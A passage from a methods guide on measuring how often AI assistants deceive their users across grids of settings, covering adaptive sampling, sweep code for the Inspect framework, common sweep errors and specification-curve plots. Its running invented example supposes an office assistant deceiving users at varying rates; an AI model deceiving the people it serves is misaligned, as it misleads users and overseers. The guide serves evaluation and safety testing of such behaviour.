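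One sampler chose swaps at random. A fixed non-uniform sampler favoured internal units with strong connections to the next layer. An adaptive sampler updated after every 100 samples, using all the results so far to favour units often involved in disagreements. The table gives the median number of samples needed over five runs.

| Task | Random | Fixed non-uniform | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that fidelity is below 70% (estimate: 55%) | 88 | 201 | 118 |
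| Show that fidelity is at least 90% (estimate: 92%) | 1,217 | 1,708 | 3,800 |

On the first task, the adaptive sampler beat the fixed non-uniform one in all five runs. But random sampling had the lowest median, so adaptation mostly made up for the disadvantage of non-uniform sampling. On the second task, the adaptive sampler needed about three times as many samples as random sampling. That ratio is very uncertain because there were only five runs, and the middle half of the adaptive results ranged from 806 to 4,031 samples.

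The difference probably arises because failures are good evidence of a low score, but showing a high score requires evidence from ordinary cases, which a sampler that targets failures selects less often. Asiaee has no proof that this holds generally.

The first task is a weak test of how well adaptive sampling finds rare failures, because the networks disagreed in about 45% of samples and random sampling found failures immediately. A safety evaluator looking for a few bad cells among thousands might benefit much more from adapting. But an assistant's behaviour varies between repeats, whereas the digit network always gives the same result for the same images and swap, so early results from an assistant are more likely to mislead. The second task seems more relevant to behavioural tests. An evaluator who wants to show that deception is rare should start with random sampling, and switch only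 if there is good evidence that failures are concentrated in a few cells.

### Correcting for unequal sampling

If the evaluator runs bad cells more often, a simple average over all runs will be too high. Asiaee corrects for this by drawing 70% of the samples from the target distribution and 30% using the adaptive rule, then weighting each result by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the actual sampling plan.

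In the grid where eight cells have a 40% deception rate and the other 56 have none, the true average is 5%. If the evaluator draws 70% of runs evenly from the whole grid and 30% from the eight bad cells, the unweighted rate will be about 15.5%. Weighting runs from the bad cells by 0.32 and all other runs by 1.43 brings the expected average back to 5%.

Here the weighted average also has a variance about 3.5 times smaller than one from random sampling, because the evaluator guessed correctly where the failures were. If the extra runs had gone to eight honest cells instead, the variance would have been 45% larger. Choosing 70% of the runs at random limits the damage from a wrong guess by keeping every weight below 1.43. When Asiaee reduced the random share to 30% with the fixed non-uniform sampler, the median number of samples needed to show 95% fidelity was 575, compared with 223 for purely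 random sampling.

If early results decided how many runs each cell got, the average across cells can be biased even when every cell has equal weight. Suppose every cell has a true deception rate of 10%, and the evaluator uses the two-stage plan above, adding 50 runs wherever the first ten showed any deception. About a third of the cells will show none by chance, so they get no more runs and stay at 0%. The average of the 64 measured rates will be about 7.1% instead of 10%. Using only the new runs for the flagged cells lowers it further, to 6.5%. The evaluator should calculate the grid's average from the first stage, where every cell had ten runs, and use the later runs only to estimate the flagged cells' rates.

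### Rechecking the worst cells

Those later runs matter because the cells that look worst after a search look that way partly by chance. In the earlier example, every cell had a true rate of 10%, but the highest measured rate was about 20% through chance alone. Another 50 repeats of that cell would give 10% on average.

*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed between evaluations, especially with small budgets. Choosing prompts by the lower end of their confidence intervals made the choice more stable when results were noisy. An evaluator looking for high deception rates can rank prompts the same way, so that a prompt with one deception in two runs doesn't outrank one with 20 in 50.

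Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the same bias in searches for the best prompt in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They freeze a shortlist when the search ends and test it on separate questions. They then repeatedly split those questions, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. Freezing the shortlist is equally useful when searching for the worst cells, but their weighting is less suitable for estimating the rate in the single worst cell. In their main experiments, a candidate that scores 60% gets only about 11% more weight than one that scores 50%, so the result is close to the shortlist's average. To estimate the worst cell's rate, the evaluator should choose the cell, run it again and report only the new runs.

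New runs of the same task are enough to support a claim about that cell, but a claim that a certain wording causes deception in office work in general also needs new tasks.

### What to disclose about an adaptive run

Changes to the model are a particular problem for adaptive runs. If a company updates the model halfway through, the early runs test the old version across the whole grid, while the later runs test the new version mostly in the worst cells. Rerunning a few ordinary cells at the end would help detect the change.

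Readers cannot check any of these corrections from the final rates alone. Ortin's reporting standard asks for the number of runs, the minimum sample, the stopping criterion and the budget. Asiaee's checklist adds the target distribution, the share of adaptive samples and any correction for multiple comparisons. For an adaptive run over a grid, the report should disclose:

- the aim, and whether the evaluator set it before the first run;
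- the rule for choosing the next cell, including any model or earlier data behind its predictions;
- the stopping rule, how often the evaluator checked it, and whether the precision target, the limit or the budget ended the run;
- the number of runs in every cell, including cells that the rule dropped early;
- the order and dates of the runs, with the model version;
- the probability of choosing each cell at each step, if the average depends on weights;
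- the type of interval, and whether it stays valid when the results decide when to stop;
- which rates come from the search and which from fresh repeats;
- any change to the rules after the first results, with the reason.

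## Running a sweep with evaluation software

After choosing the cells, the evaluator needs software that runs each one with the right settings and records which settings produced which transcript. A script with a few loops can do this for a small grid. A framework helps when runs fail halfway, or when the evaluator wants to regrade the same transcripts months later. The main example here is Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Meridian Labs.

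### Tasks, repeats and logs

Inspect calls an evaluation a task. The framework's documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*, divides a task into three parts:

- The dataset contains the inputs, or samples.
- The solver produces an answer to each sample, through a single model call or an agent that works over many turns.
- The scorer grades the answer.

Tasks can take parameters, which let the evaluator run variants without editing the code. UK AISI's *Tasks* gives the example of swapping one system prompt file for another. In the invented office-agent example, a single task could have parameters for five of the six factors, and the sixth, the reasoning budget, is a standard model setting. In Inspect, repeats are "epochs", so running a dataset of one sample for 50 epochs produces the 50 transcripts of one cell.

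Each task produces a log file containing its settings, token counts, errors, transcripts and scores. Interrupted tasks produce logs too, so UK AISI's *Log Files* tells users to check a log's status before analysing it.

### Writing the grid as a specification

Inspect Flow is a companion package from Meridian Labs for running many tasks. Meridian Labs' *Matrixing* describes two kinds of functions. Matrix functions generate every combination, so two models and two temperatures give four evaluations. "With" functions apply one setting to everything in a list, so two models with one temperature give two evaluations.

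This specification for the office-agent grid uses both, with options again coded as −1 and +1:

```python
from itertools import product
from inspect_flow import (
    FlowSpec, FlowTask, configs_matrix, tasks_matrix, tasks_with
)

cells = [
    {"reason": a, "wording": b, "tools": c, "context": d, "user": f}
    for a, b, c, d, f in product([-1, 1], repeat=5)
]

FlowSpec(
    log_dir="logs/office-full",
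    tasks=tasks_with(
        task=tasks_matrix(
            task=FlowTask(name="office.py@office_agent", epochs=50),
            args=cells,
            config=configs_matrix(reasoning_effort=["low", "high"]),
        ),
        model="provider/model-2026-09-01",
    ),
)
```

The list contains the 32 combinations of factors A, B, C, D and F. The matrix function crosses them with the two reasoning budgets to give 64 cells, and the "with" function assigns the same model to every cell. The task's own code must convert each −1 or +1 into a prompt, a tool format or a user's name.

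To run a fraction, the evaluator replaces the full product with a list of chosen cells. The 16-cell design with matched pairs, which sets E = BC and F = BD (see "Running a balanced or random part of the grid"), needs only this list of tasks, plus an import of Inspect's `GenerateConfig`:

```python
tasks=[
    FlowTask(
        name="office.py@office_agent",
        model="provider/model-2026-09-01",
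        epochs=50,
        args={"reason": a, "wording": b, "tools": c,
              "context": d, "user": b * d},
        config=GenerateConfig(
            reasoning_effort="high" if b * c == 1 else "low"
        ),
    )
    for a, b, c, d in product([-1, 1], repeat=4)
]
```

Meridian Labs' *Spec* explains that these files are ordinary Python, so the list can also come from a design program or a random draw. An evaluator who draws cells at random should save the list or fix the random seed, because Flow executes the file each time it loads it and an unseeded draw would produce different cells after each restart.

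### Previewing the sweep and fixing the software

Running Flow with the `--dry-run` option shows which evaluations would run, without starting them. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Flow*, a dry run imports the tasks, fills in the defaults, expands the matrix functions and checks for existing logs. The evaluator should see one evaluation per cell, which means 64 for the full grid or 16 for the fraction.

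The software should also stay the same throughout the sweep. Meridian Labs' *Advanced* recommends running in an isolated environment with a fixed Python version, exact package versions and a lockfile, which records the version of every installed package. It also shows how to prevent Flow from starting if the evaluator hasn't committed all code changes to version control.

These precautions matter because the software changes quickly. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists 11 versions of Inspect between 6 and 31 October 2026. One changed the order of text and images in some prompts, with a warning that baselines might shift on a rerun. An evaluator who upgraded halfway through a sweep could therefore run the later cells on a slightly different test.

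### Resuming, caching and batching

Inspect can run many tasks together as an evaluation set, and Flow uses this feature. UK AISI's *Eval Sets* explains that Inspect retries failed tasks up to ten times by default and tracks finished work in the log directory. If the sweep still stops early, the evaluator runs the same command again and Inspect continues with the unfinished work.

The evaluator can also add repeats by running the command again with a higher repeat count, which makes it easy to run every cell ten times before running any cell 50 times. Each grid, and each revision of it, should have its own log directory. Inspect identifies tasks partly by their parameters, so if the evaluator rewrites the prompt behind `wording=1` and resumes, Inspect may treat transcripts from the old prompt as already complete.

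Caching saves a model's responses and returns them when the same request comes up again. It saves money while the evaluator is still working on the code, but resuming a sweep doesn't require it. Inspect normally keeps a cached response for a week. UK AISI's *Caching* lists what has to match before Inspect reuses one: the model's name and address, the messages, the model settings, the tools and the repeat number. If the repeat number didn't have to match, all 50 repeats could get the same response.

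Batch processing sends requests to the model's provider in groups, typically at half the price. It suits tests that need only one or two calls per sample, and Gringras used it for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. UK AISI's *Batch Mode* warns that agents can take days, because each turn must wait for the previous one. Batches usually finish within an hour but can take 24 hours, so an office assistant that takes 15 turns might need 15 hours, or 15 days in the worst case. Batches are better suited to grading the transcripts afterwards, since a judge usually needs only one call per transcript.

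### Four scoring rules from one set of transcripts

Inspect can run a task without scoring it and grade the saved log later. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes a command, `inspect score`, that applies any scorer to an existing log, and a Python function that can do the same in a loop over several judge models. By default, Inspect adds new scores alongside the old ones. The evaluator should keep that default, because the alternative deletes the old scores.

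For the office-agent example, suppose each judge rates a transcript's deceptiveness from 0 to 10. The lower bar counts ratings of 3 or more as deceptive, and the higher bar counts ratings of 6 or more. One transcript might get these results:

| Judge | Rating | Lower bar | Higher bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | Deceptive | Honest |
| Second | 7 | Deceptive | Deceptive |

Two judge calls per transcript give all four verdicts, because the bars are applied to ratings the judge has already given. An Inspect scorer can return several named scores at once, which UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* recommends when the scores share expensive work. Grading all 3,200 transcripts this way takes 6,400 judge calls, compared with 12,800 if the evaluator wrote each bar into the judge's instructions.

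Inspect's built-in model-graded scorers use the model under test as the judge unless the evaluator names another, so the model would grade its own honesty. If the evaluator lists several judges, Inspect takes a majority vote and resolves ties in favour of the first judge listed. With two judges, every disagreement is a tie, so the second judge would never change a verdict. To get separate results, the evaluator has to score the log once with each judge.

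### Other frameworks

Arize's Phoenix records detailed traces of an application's model and tool calls. It can resume an incomplete experiment by running only the missing or failed repeats, and it can score or rescore completed runs. Users would probably have to write the loop over the grid themselves and run each cell as a separate experiment.

Lighteval, from the AI company Hugging Face, saves model responses so that users can compare several metrics on the same outputs, as the company's *Caching System* describes. The saved responses are enough to rescore answers to test questions, but judging whether an agent deceived its user also requires the tool calls and their results. Lighteval users would probably have to write their own code to run a sweep too.

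Inspect with Flow seems the most convenient of the three for a grid of agent tests. An existing test suite in another framework is still usable if it saves full transcripts, because the loop over cells is easy to write.

### How a sweep goes wrong

Most failures in a sweep still produce a complete set of results, but something in it is wrong, and the error can be mistaken for a finding.

**Dropped settings.** Gringras planned to run every model at temperature 0 with a seed of 42 (a seed makes random output easier to reproduce). All six models ran through LiteLLM, a package that provides one interface to many companies' models. It was set to drop unsupported settings silently. Anthropic's interface does not accept a seed, so Opus 4.6 ran without one. GPT-5.2 does not accept a temperature, so the test software left it out.

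Neither setting was a factor in that comparison. If temperature had been a factor, GPT-5.2's cells would have been labelled with different temperatures but run at the same one, and its results would have falsely appeared robust to temperature. The same could happen with many current models. UK AISI's *Using Models* notes that Anthropic's models always reject the temperature setting, and OpenAI's reasoning models reject it while reasoning is on. Inspect drops the setting too, but it prints a warning.

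An evaluator can also override a factor by accident. Adding `--reasoning-effort medium` to an Inspect command applies it to every model in the run, including those individually set to low or high. A bug in Inspect, fixed on 6 October 2026, could also override settings by applying those of the first request to other simultaneous requests to locally run Hugging Face models.

When a setting never reaches the model, the results for its two options differ only by chance. A setting that reaches the model but has no effect produces the same pattern, so the evaluator has to check the requests sent to the model. By default, Inspect saves the raw requests for only the first few calls to each model, which may not cover every cell. The `--log-model-api` option saves all of them.

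**Model updates.** Gringras used the undated name `mistral-large-latest`, which can point to a newer version after an update. The specification above lists the cells without a reason to deceive first, so if the provider updated the model halfway through, the resulting change in behavior could look like an effect of having a reason to deceive. A dated model name, like the one Yorke used, protects against this best. If there isn't one, the evaluator can run all the cells a few times before adding more repeats, so that an update affects every cell about equally. They should also turn caching off, because the cache could keep returning the old version's answers under the same name.

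**Errors can be concentrated in some cells.** In the March 2026 version of Gringras's study, Gemini appeared 7.0 points less safe under ReAct than when asked directly. That analysis counted unreadable answers as unsafe. When those answers were excluded, Gemini appeared 0.1 points safer under ReAct.

Inspect normally stops a task at the first error, but the evaluator can allow a certain share of runs to fail, and those runs are not scored. Suppose the assistant deceives its user in ten of 50 runs, and five of those ten crash because deceiving takes more steps. The remaining runs give a deception rate of 5/45, or 11%, instead of 20%.

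Retrying the crashed runs doesn't correct the bias, because each new attempt is also more likely to finish if the assistant behaves honestly. The expected rate stays at 11%, but the gaps disappear from the results. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns about this kind of bias and recommends comparing retried samples with the rest. Inspect records the original errors, so the evaluator can count them by cell.

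**Truncated outputs.** A response that reaches its length limit may stop in mid-sentence or come back empty, as many capped responses did in Gringras's study. In a deception test, an assistant that is cut off before it acts may look honest. Truncation is most likely in cells with a high reasoning budget, because the reasoning can use up the limit. The signs are many responses of exactly the same length and stop reasons that indicate a limit. Truncation can also have causes outside the evaluator's own settings. For example, Inspect's release of 31 October 2026 fixed a problem that had cut off long responses from Gemini models.

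**Repeated answers from a cache.** Inspect's `per_epoch=False` option lets repeats share cached responses. Suppose the true deception rate is 10% in all 64 office-agent cells, but every repeat reuses the first one's responses. About six cells would then show a rate of 100% and the rest 0%. The average would be about right, but the deception rate would appear to depend entirely on the set-up.

### Checks on a pilot run

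In the office-agent example, a pilot with three runs per cell would produce 192 transcripts and cost about $77. Three runs are too few to measure deception in any one cell, but the pilot can catch most set-up errors, because they tend to affect every run of a cell. Rarer problems are easier to spot when the evaluator pools the runs by option, since each option of each factor has 96 runs.

Turning scoring off during the pilot lets the evaluator fix problems without seeing deception rates that might influence the choice of options. They can then make these checks:

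1. Count the logs. Every planned combination should appear once, with three finished runs.
2. Compare the raw requests from pairs of cells that differ in one factor. The first request in each should differ only in that factor, and every planned setting should be there.
3. Check that each factor has its direct effect. High-budget cells should use more reasoning tokens, for example, and long-context cells more input tokens.
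4. Compare the three repeats of each cell. Identical transcripts, especially with the same response ID from the provider, suggest that the answers came from a cache.
5. Count errors, retries, refusals and truncated responses for each option. Inspect's scanners, which UK AISI describes as similar to scorers, can also search transcripts for refusals, runtime errors and badly configured environments.
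6. Stop the sweep on purpose and restart it, to confirm that it keeps the finished runs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives similar advice for Hawk, its software for running Inspect. Hawk can save progress within long runs, but if the set-up is wrong it silently saves nothing.
7. Work out the actual cost per transcript for each option. If long contexts cost three times as much as short ones, the budget for the full sweep may be wrong.
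8. Read at least one transcript from every cell, then try the scorer on a few transcripts written for the purpose, some honest and some deceptive.

Reading transcripts matters because some errors produce believable results. Gringras found two such errors by reading the exact prompts and responses. In a side experiment, two agent frameworks differed by 48 percentage points on questions about AI, but the program that extracted the answers had read the word "I" at the start of a sentence as a choice of option I. Fixing this reduced the gap to 15 points. In another test, the models never chose "unknown" on the bias questions, which looked like severe bias, but the software had left out the answer options.

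If the pilot leads to no changes, the evaluator can keep the pilot's runs and raise the number of repeats from three to 50. If they change any prompt, tool or setting, they should start again in a new log directory and leave those runs out of the results.

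## Plotting the results of every specification

A finished sweep leaves the evaluator with a long table of rates, 256 of them in the invented office-agent example. A specification curve turns such a table into one picture, with the results in order of size at the top and the options behind each result underneath. The evaluator builds it in five steps:

1. Calculate one estimate per specification, with a 95% interval.
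2. Sort the specifications from the lowest estimate to the highest and give each its own column.
3. Draw each estimate as a point and its interval as a vertical line, then add a reference line, such as zero for a difference or a safety limit for a rate.
4. Mark the headline specification, which is the one the evaluator would have reported alone and should have named before the first run.
5. Underneath, draw one row per option, grouped by factor, with a mark in each column whose specification uses that option.

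One curve can show all 128 differences between having and not having a reason to deceive, but the rates with a reason and the rates without one need separate curves.

One column can also hold several results. In Gringras's curve, each of the 18 columns has a point for each of the three scaffolds, and the columns are sorted by their map-reduce estimates. The vertical axis shows odds ratios on a logarithmic scale, so halving and doubling the odds look equally large.

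### Reading a small curve

The table below has the layout of a specification curve. It covers eight office-agent configurations, all scored under one rule. Each includes a reason to deceive, a short context and a named user. The numbers are invented, and the headline configuration is in bold.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception rate (%) | 0 | **2** | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 24 | 30 |
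| 95% interval (%) | 0–7 | **0–10** | 1–13 | 2–16 | 3–19 | 4–21 | 14–37 | 19–44 |
| First paraphrase | ● | ● | | | ● | ● | | |
| Second paraphrase | | | ● | ● | | | ● | ● |
| JSON tools | | ● | ● | | | ● | | ● |
| Plain-text tools | ● | | | ● | ● | | ● | |
| Low reasoning budget | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | |
| High reasoning budget | | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● |

Each column represents one configuration. The headline result comes from the second column, where the assistant deceived its user in one of 50 runs (2%). Six of the other seven configurations had higher rates, so reporting only the headline rate would have made the assistant look safer than it usually was.

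The rows show which options matter. The marks for a high reasoning budget are all on the right, so deception is more common with a high budget. The marks for tool format are scattered, and the average rate is 11.5% with JSON and 9.5% with plain text, a difference smaller than its standard error of about three points. The two worst configurations share the second paraphrase and a high budget, which suggests the evaluator should look at those two factors together.

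### A robust finding and a fragile one

Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to a field experiment in which researchers answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, some of which were randomly given distinctively Black names. Two regression models, three samples (men, women or both) and 15 measures of résumé quality combined to give 90 specifications. In all 90, applicants with Black names got fewer callbacks, with a median gap of 3.1 percentage points, and 85 of the estimates were statistically significant.

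Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the applicants 500 times and recalculated all 90 estimates each time to see what chance alone would produce. They sorted each set of estimates and recorded the middle 95% of the results at every position. The whole observed curve was outside this range, as expected for a robust finding.

The claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people is fragile. The curve from the real data looked much like the curves from shuffled data. The real data gave 37 significant estimates, and 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets gave at least that many.

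The distance between the curve and the chance range is much better evidence of an effect than the number of estimates on one side of zero, because specifications that share the same data tend to agree even when there is no effect. In the résumé experiment, the published test implies that all 90 estimates fell on the same side of zero in about a quarter of the shuffled data sets. Without the shuffled curves, a reader could easily have read too much into the hurricane result, where 1,704 of the 1,728 estimates were in the predicted direction.

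A third finding was in between. Applicants with Black names seemed to benefit less from a better résumé in 79 of the 90 specifications, but only 13 estimates were significant and the whole curve stayed within the range expected by chance.

### How much spread comes from chance

A sorted curve always slopes upwards, even when the points differ only by chance. If all 64 office-agent configurations had a true deception rate of 10%, running each one 50 times would still give a curve from about 2% to about 20%.

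The table compares this case with a grid that has the same average but a true rate of 40% in 16 configurations and zero in the other 48.

| Position in the sorted curve | Same rate everywhere: typical result (%) | Same rate everywhere: middle 95% of results (%) | Failures in 16 configurations: typical result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2 | 0–4 | 0 |
| 16th | 6 | 6–8 | 0 |
| 48th | 12 | 12–14 | 0 |
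| Highest | 20 | 18–26 | 52 |

The evaluator can draw the chance range behind the observed points by simulating grids in which every configuration has the same rate. This Python code does so for one scoring rule, given `deceptive`, an array with the number of deceptive runs in each configuration:

```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
runs = np.full(64, 50)                  # runs per configuration
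pooled = deceptive.sum() / runs.sum()   # overall deception rate

simulated = rng.binomial(runs, pooled, size=(10_000, 64)) / runs
simulated.sort(axis=1)
low, middle, high = np.percentile(simulated, [2.5, 50, 97.5], axis=0)
```

If some configurations had more runs than others, `runs` should contain the actual number for each. In the eight-configuration example, the overall rate is 10.5%, and chance alone would produce a highest rate of 30% or more in only about 1 in 1,000 such plots.

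For the 128 differences, the evaluator needs a different simulation, in which a reason to deceive has no effect but the other factors may. They can take the 100 transcripts in each matched pair, shuffle which ones count as having a reason, and recalculate the differences. The shuffle must keep each transcript's four verdicts together, because the scoring rules tend to agree.

The 95% range applies to each position separately, so one of 64 points can easily fall outside it by chance. Gringras's caption includes a similar warning about the intervals around single estimates. Testing the whole curve requires a joint test (see "Summarising and testing the distribution").

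Another way to deal with noise is to pull each estimate toward the average. If *p* is a configuration's measured rate and *m* the average over all configurations, the adjusted rate is

*m* + *w*(*p* − *m*), where *w* = (total variance − noise variance) / total variance.

The total variance is the variance of the measured rates, and the noise variance is the part expected from the limited number of runs. In the eight-configuration example, the total is about 116 squared percentage points and the noise about 17, so *w* is about 0.85. The highest rate moves from 30% to 27% and the lowest from 0% to just under 2%. If all 64 configurations had a true rate of 10%, nearly all the variance would be noise, *w* would be close to zero, and the sloping curve would become an almost flat line at 10%.

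Adjusted estimates are better for judging the overall spread, but they can make a rare bad configuration look milder than it is. If the model really does deceive far more often under one configuration than under the other 63, the formula still pulls that configuration's estimate toward the rest. The evaluator should also plot the measured rates, perhaps as faint points behind the adjusted ones.

### When there are thousands of specifications

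With thousands of columns, the marks in the lower panel merge into solid bars. For the hurricane study, Simonsohn and colleagues drew only the 50 lowest estimates, the 50 highest and a random 200 of the rest. This keeps the extremes visible but overrepresents them, because they are a third of the drawn points but only 6% of the specifications. An evaluator who does this should state both shares in the caption.

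Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, offer three alternatives for the lower panel:

- Draw a smooth line for each option, showing its share of the specifications near each point on the curve.
- Stack those shares so that the options of one factor visibly add up to 100%.
- Draw every mark, shifted up or down by a small random amount so that the marks don't cover each other.

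In the hurricane data, the smooth lines showed that leaving out the year of the storm made extreme results more likely in both directions, which would be hard to see in a mass of dots. About half of the specifications with the lowest estimates did not adjust for the year, compared with about a fifth of those near the median, and the share rose again among the highest estimates.

In a full grid with two options per factor, the line for an option that makes no difference would stay near 50% across the whole plot. Smooth lines hide individual specifications, so the evaluator should still list the worst few configurations by name.

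### Plots for other questions

A specification curve is a good first plot, but its lower panel treats each factor separately and makes interactions hard to see. A **heat map** is better for two factors that may interact. It gives one factor the rows and the other the columns, and colours each cell by its rate. For the eight configurations above, averaging over tool format gives these deception rates:

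| | Low reasoning budget | High reasoning budget |
|---|---|---|
| First paraphrase | 1% | 9% |
| Second paraphrase | 5% | 27% |

The high budget adds 8 percentage points to the deception rate with the first paraphrase and 22 with the second. The two effects are closer on the odds scale, where the high budget multiplies the odds of deception by about ten with the first paraphrase and seven with the second. The evaluator should therefore say which scale an interaction refers to. The difference in percentage points is probably more useful to a company choosing a set-up.

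A **cumulative plot** shows how much of the grid stays at or below a given limit. The horizontal axis is the deception rate, and the vertical axis is the share of configurations at or below that rate. In the eight-configuration example, the line reaches 75% at a rate of 10%. Two or three models fit easily on the same axes. If the evaluator has set weights, the line can rise by each configuration's weight. A quantile plot shows the same information with the axes swapped.

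A **dot plot** can compare models, with one row per model and one dot per configuration in each row. In Gringras's sycophancy results, the four dots for Mistral Large 2 would lie between 30% and 33%, while those for Opus 4.6 would stretch from 32% to 50%. Colouring the dots by configuration would also show that map-reduce produced Opus 4.6's lowest result but Llama 4's highest.

Someone deciding whether to release a product may not need a curve. Gringras proposes a scorecard instead, a table with benchmarks on one side and configurations on the other. Each cell gives the change from direct prompting, with its interval. The cell is green if the estimated loss is no more than 2 points, amber if it is between 2 and 5, and red if it is more than 5. A green cell doesn't establish that the configuration is equivalent to direct prompting, and it can hide large differences between models, as it does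 for sycophancy under map-reduce. A second panel therefore breaks the results down by model.

The scorecard also converts each loss into the number of queries that would produce one extra unsafe response. For map-reduce, the number is 14 overall, but 5 on TruthfulQA and 12 on BBQ. Gringras deliberately leaves out an overall score for each model. Such a score had an estimated reliability of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 (confidence interval 0 to 0.88), so Gringras could not tell from the data whether it would be useful.

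### Plotting a grid with missing cells

If the two worst configurations in the example had crashed, the curve would have six points between 0% and 10% and would look reassuring. A plot of a partly run grid should therefore show how many configurations the evaluator ran, how many the full grid contains, and which ones are missing.

*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a study of how much news outlets around the world report on China. The reanalysis covered 144 combinations of choices, and some of the statistical models never finished running. Black stars in the lower panel of the plot marked the options behind each failure. All the failures came from the same statistical model with the same two data filters, which a plot of the successful results alone would not have shown.

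Linde and colleagues then ran every combination ten times and split the plot by the number of successful attempts. Every combination succeeded at least half the time, so a single failure did not mean a combination was unworkable.

In another reanalysis, of friendships in 34 school classes, they split the plot by the number of classes with usable results, which ranged from 3 to 12. For one hypothesis, 5 of the 324 estimates had intervals that included zero, and all 5 used only three or four classes. These weak results may reflect a lack of data more than a different answer.

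An evaluator can adapt this to a safety grid with a few rules:

- Put missing configurations in a separate strip at the right of the curve, with marks for their options but no estimate.
- Use different symbols for configurations that the design left out, that failed, and that the evaluator excluded afterwards.
- In a heat map, use hatching or grey for missing cells, never the colour for a rate of zero.
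- Draw predicted rates as hollow points, so that nobody mistakes them for measurements.
- Give the number of runs per configuration if it varies, as it will after an adaptive run.

Averages in the same column of a heat map should cover the same benchmarks, because even a clearly labelled gap can distort a comparison. One of Gringras's heat maps gives the safety rate under direct prompting as 89.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 85.2% for Opus 4.6. Gringras notes that Gemini has no sycophancy results, but sycophancy was the benchmark where the other models scored lowest. Leaving it out for Opus 4.6 as well would raise its rate to about 94% and reverse the order.

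A plot can mark a missing cell because the evaluator listed it, but it cannot mark an option that nobody thought of or show whether the listed options were fair alternatives (see "Choosing which settings belong in the grid"). It also cannot reveal an error that affects every specification equally. For example, Gringras's specification curve did not reveal that the program had read the word "I" as an answer.

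The curve also gives every configuration the same width, however often it occurs in use. Suppose 90% of customers in the eight-configuration example had the second paraphrase and a high reasoning budget, with the rest spread evenly over the other configurations. The deception rate across customers would be about 25%, although three-quarters of the curve is at or below 10%.

### Software for drawing the curve

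specr (2026) and *speccurvieR* (Sember, 2026) are packages for R, a programming language for statistics, designed to fit many regression models to existing data and plot the estimates. A new version of specr came out on 16 October 2026, and version 1.0.0 of *speccurvieR* came out on 18 July 2026.

specr can now draw the chance range too. specr's *Inference with specification curve analysis* demonstrates this with 24 specifications of one invented data set. When the software removed the effect and resampled the data, anywhere from none to ten of the 24 estimates were usually still significant in the same direction. This is another reason not to judge a curve by counting significant points.

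The function behind this, `infer_curve()`, doesn't support logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes. But linear regression works for the office-agent differences. If the data have one row per transcript, with deception and the reason to deceive both coded as 0 or 1, the slope equals the difference between the deception rates with and without a reason to deceive.

Evaluators should avoid `boot_null()`, an older function available only in a development version of specr. It made the range of results expected by chance too narrow. In simulations with no effect, its test of the median gave false positives about 30% of the time instead of 5%. Anyone who has published results from it should recalculate them.

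An evaluator who already has a table of rates can plot them without fitting any models. *Specification Curve Analysis* (Cosme, 2022) gives R code that sorts a table of estimates and draws the two panels with a general plotting package. The code needs only the estimates, the ends of their intervals and the options used for each one. The tutorial colours points by whether they differ significantly from zero, which makes sense for differences but not for deception rates. For rates, the evaluator could colour the points whose whole interval is above the safety limit.

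## Summarising and testing the distribution

A plot shows the whole spread of results, but someone deciding whether to release a product usually wants a few numbers, and the right ones depend on the question. The table uses the eight invented configurations from "Plotting the results of every specification", whose deception rates ranged from 0% to 30%, and assumes a safety limit of 12%.

| Question | Summary | Result |
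|---|---|---|
| How does the assistant behave in a typical configuration? | Median | 7% |
| In what share of all tasks will it deceive its user? | Mean, weighted by use | 10.5% with equal weights |
| How bad are the bad configurations? | 90th percentile | 26% |
| How bad is the worst one? | Highest rate | 30% |
| How much of the grid is over the limit? | Share of configurations above 12% | 25% |

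The median would still be 7% if the assistant deceived its user in every run of the two worst configurations. Only the weighted mean predicts how many users the assistant will deceive, and it depends heavily on the weights. It was about 25% with the customer shares assumed in the plotting section.

Random error mostly cancels out in a mean, but it inflates upper percentiles and puts some configurations on the wrong side of a limit. If all 64 office-agent configurations had a true rate of 10%, about 15 of them would have measured rates above 12% after 50 runs each. The evaluator can classify configurations by their confidence intervals instead of their measured rates. Of the eight configurations, two have 95% intervals entirely above 12%, two have intervals entirely below it, and four could be on either side. The share above the limit is probably between 25% and 75%, and narrowing that range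 takes more runs.

A company may also want to know the chance that the assistant completes 60 tasks without deceiving anyone. That chance is about 30% at a deception rate of 2% and about 0.2% at a rate of 10%, so small errors in the rate cause large errors in the estimated chance. Tironi and colleagues did a similar calculation for capability tasks, using ten trials per task to estimate the chance of 60 successes in a row. They reduced the average error from 12.0 to 4.9 points by first estimating the shared distribution of success rates.

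### Averages and worst cases

An average over the grid can hide a dangerous configuration. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that each step of averaging can obscure how a model performs in particular domains, and cites a benchmark where some models led the overall ranking but none was consistently best across scenarios. Suppose the office assistant handles a million tasks a day and deceives its user in only one configuration, at a rate of 40%. If that configuration accounts for 0.1% of use, the weighted average is only 0.04%, but the assistant still deceives 400 people a day, who may all work for the same company.

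The worst case depends partly on how many configurations an evaluator tests. Testing 64 will tend to produce a worse result than testing eight, even for the same model, partly because chance inflates the highest measured rate. The worst case may also come from a combination that no product uses, such as long documents with a tool format that the company dropped a year ago.

Much of this disagreement comes down to who chooses the configuration in real use. If thousands of customers choose for ordinary reasons, the weighted average describes what they will experience. A company that will use one configuration needs the rate for that one. If someone might search for a configuration that makes the assistant deceive people, the worst case matters most.

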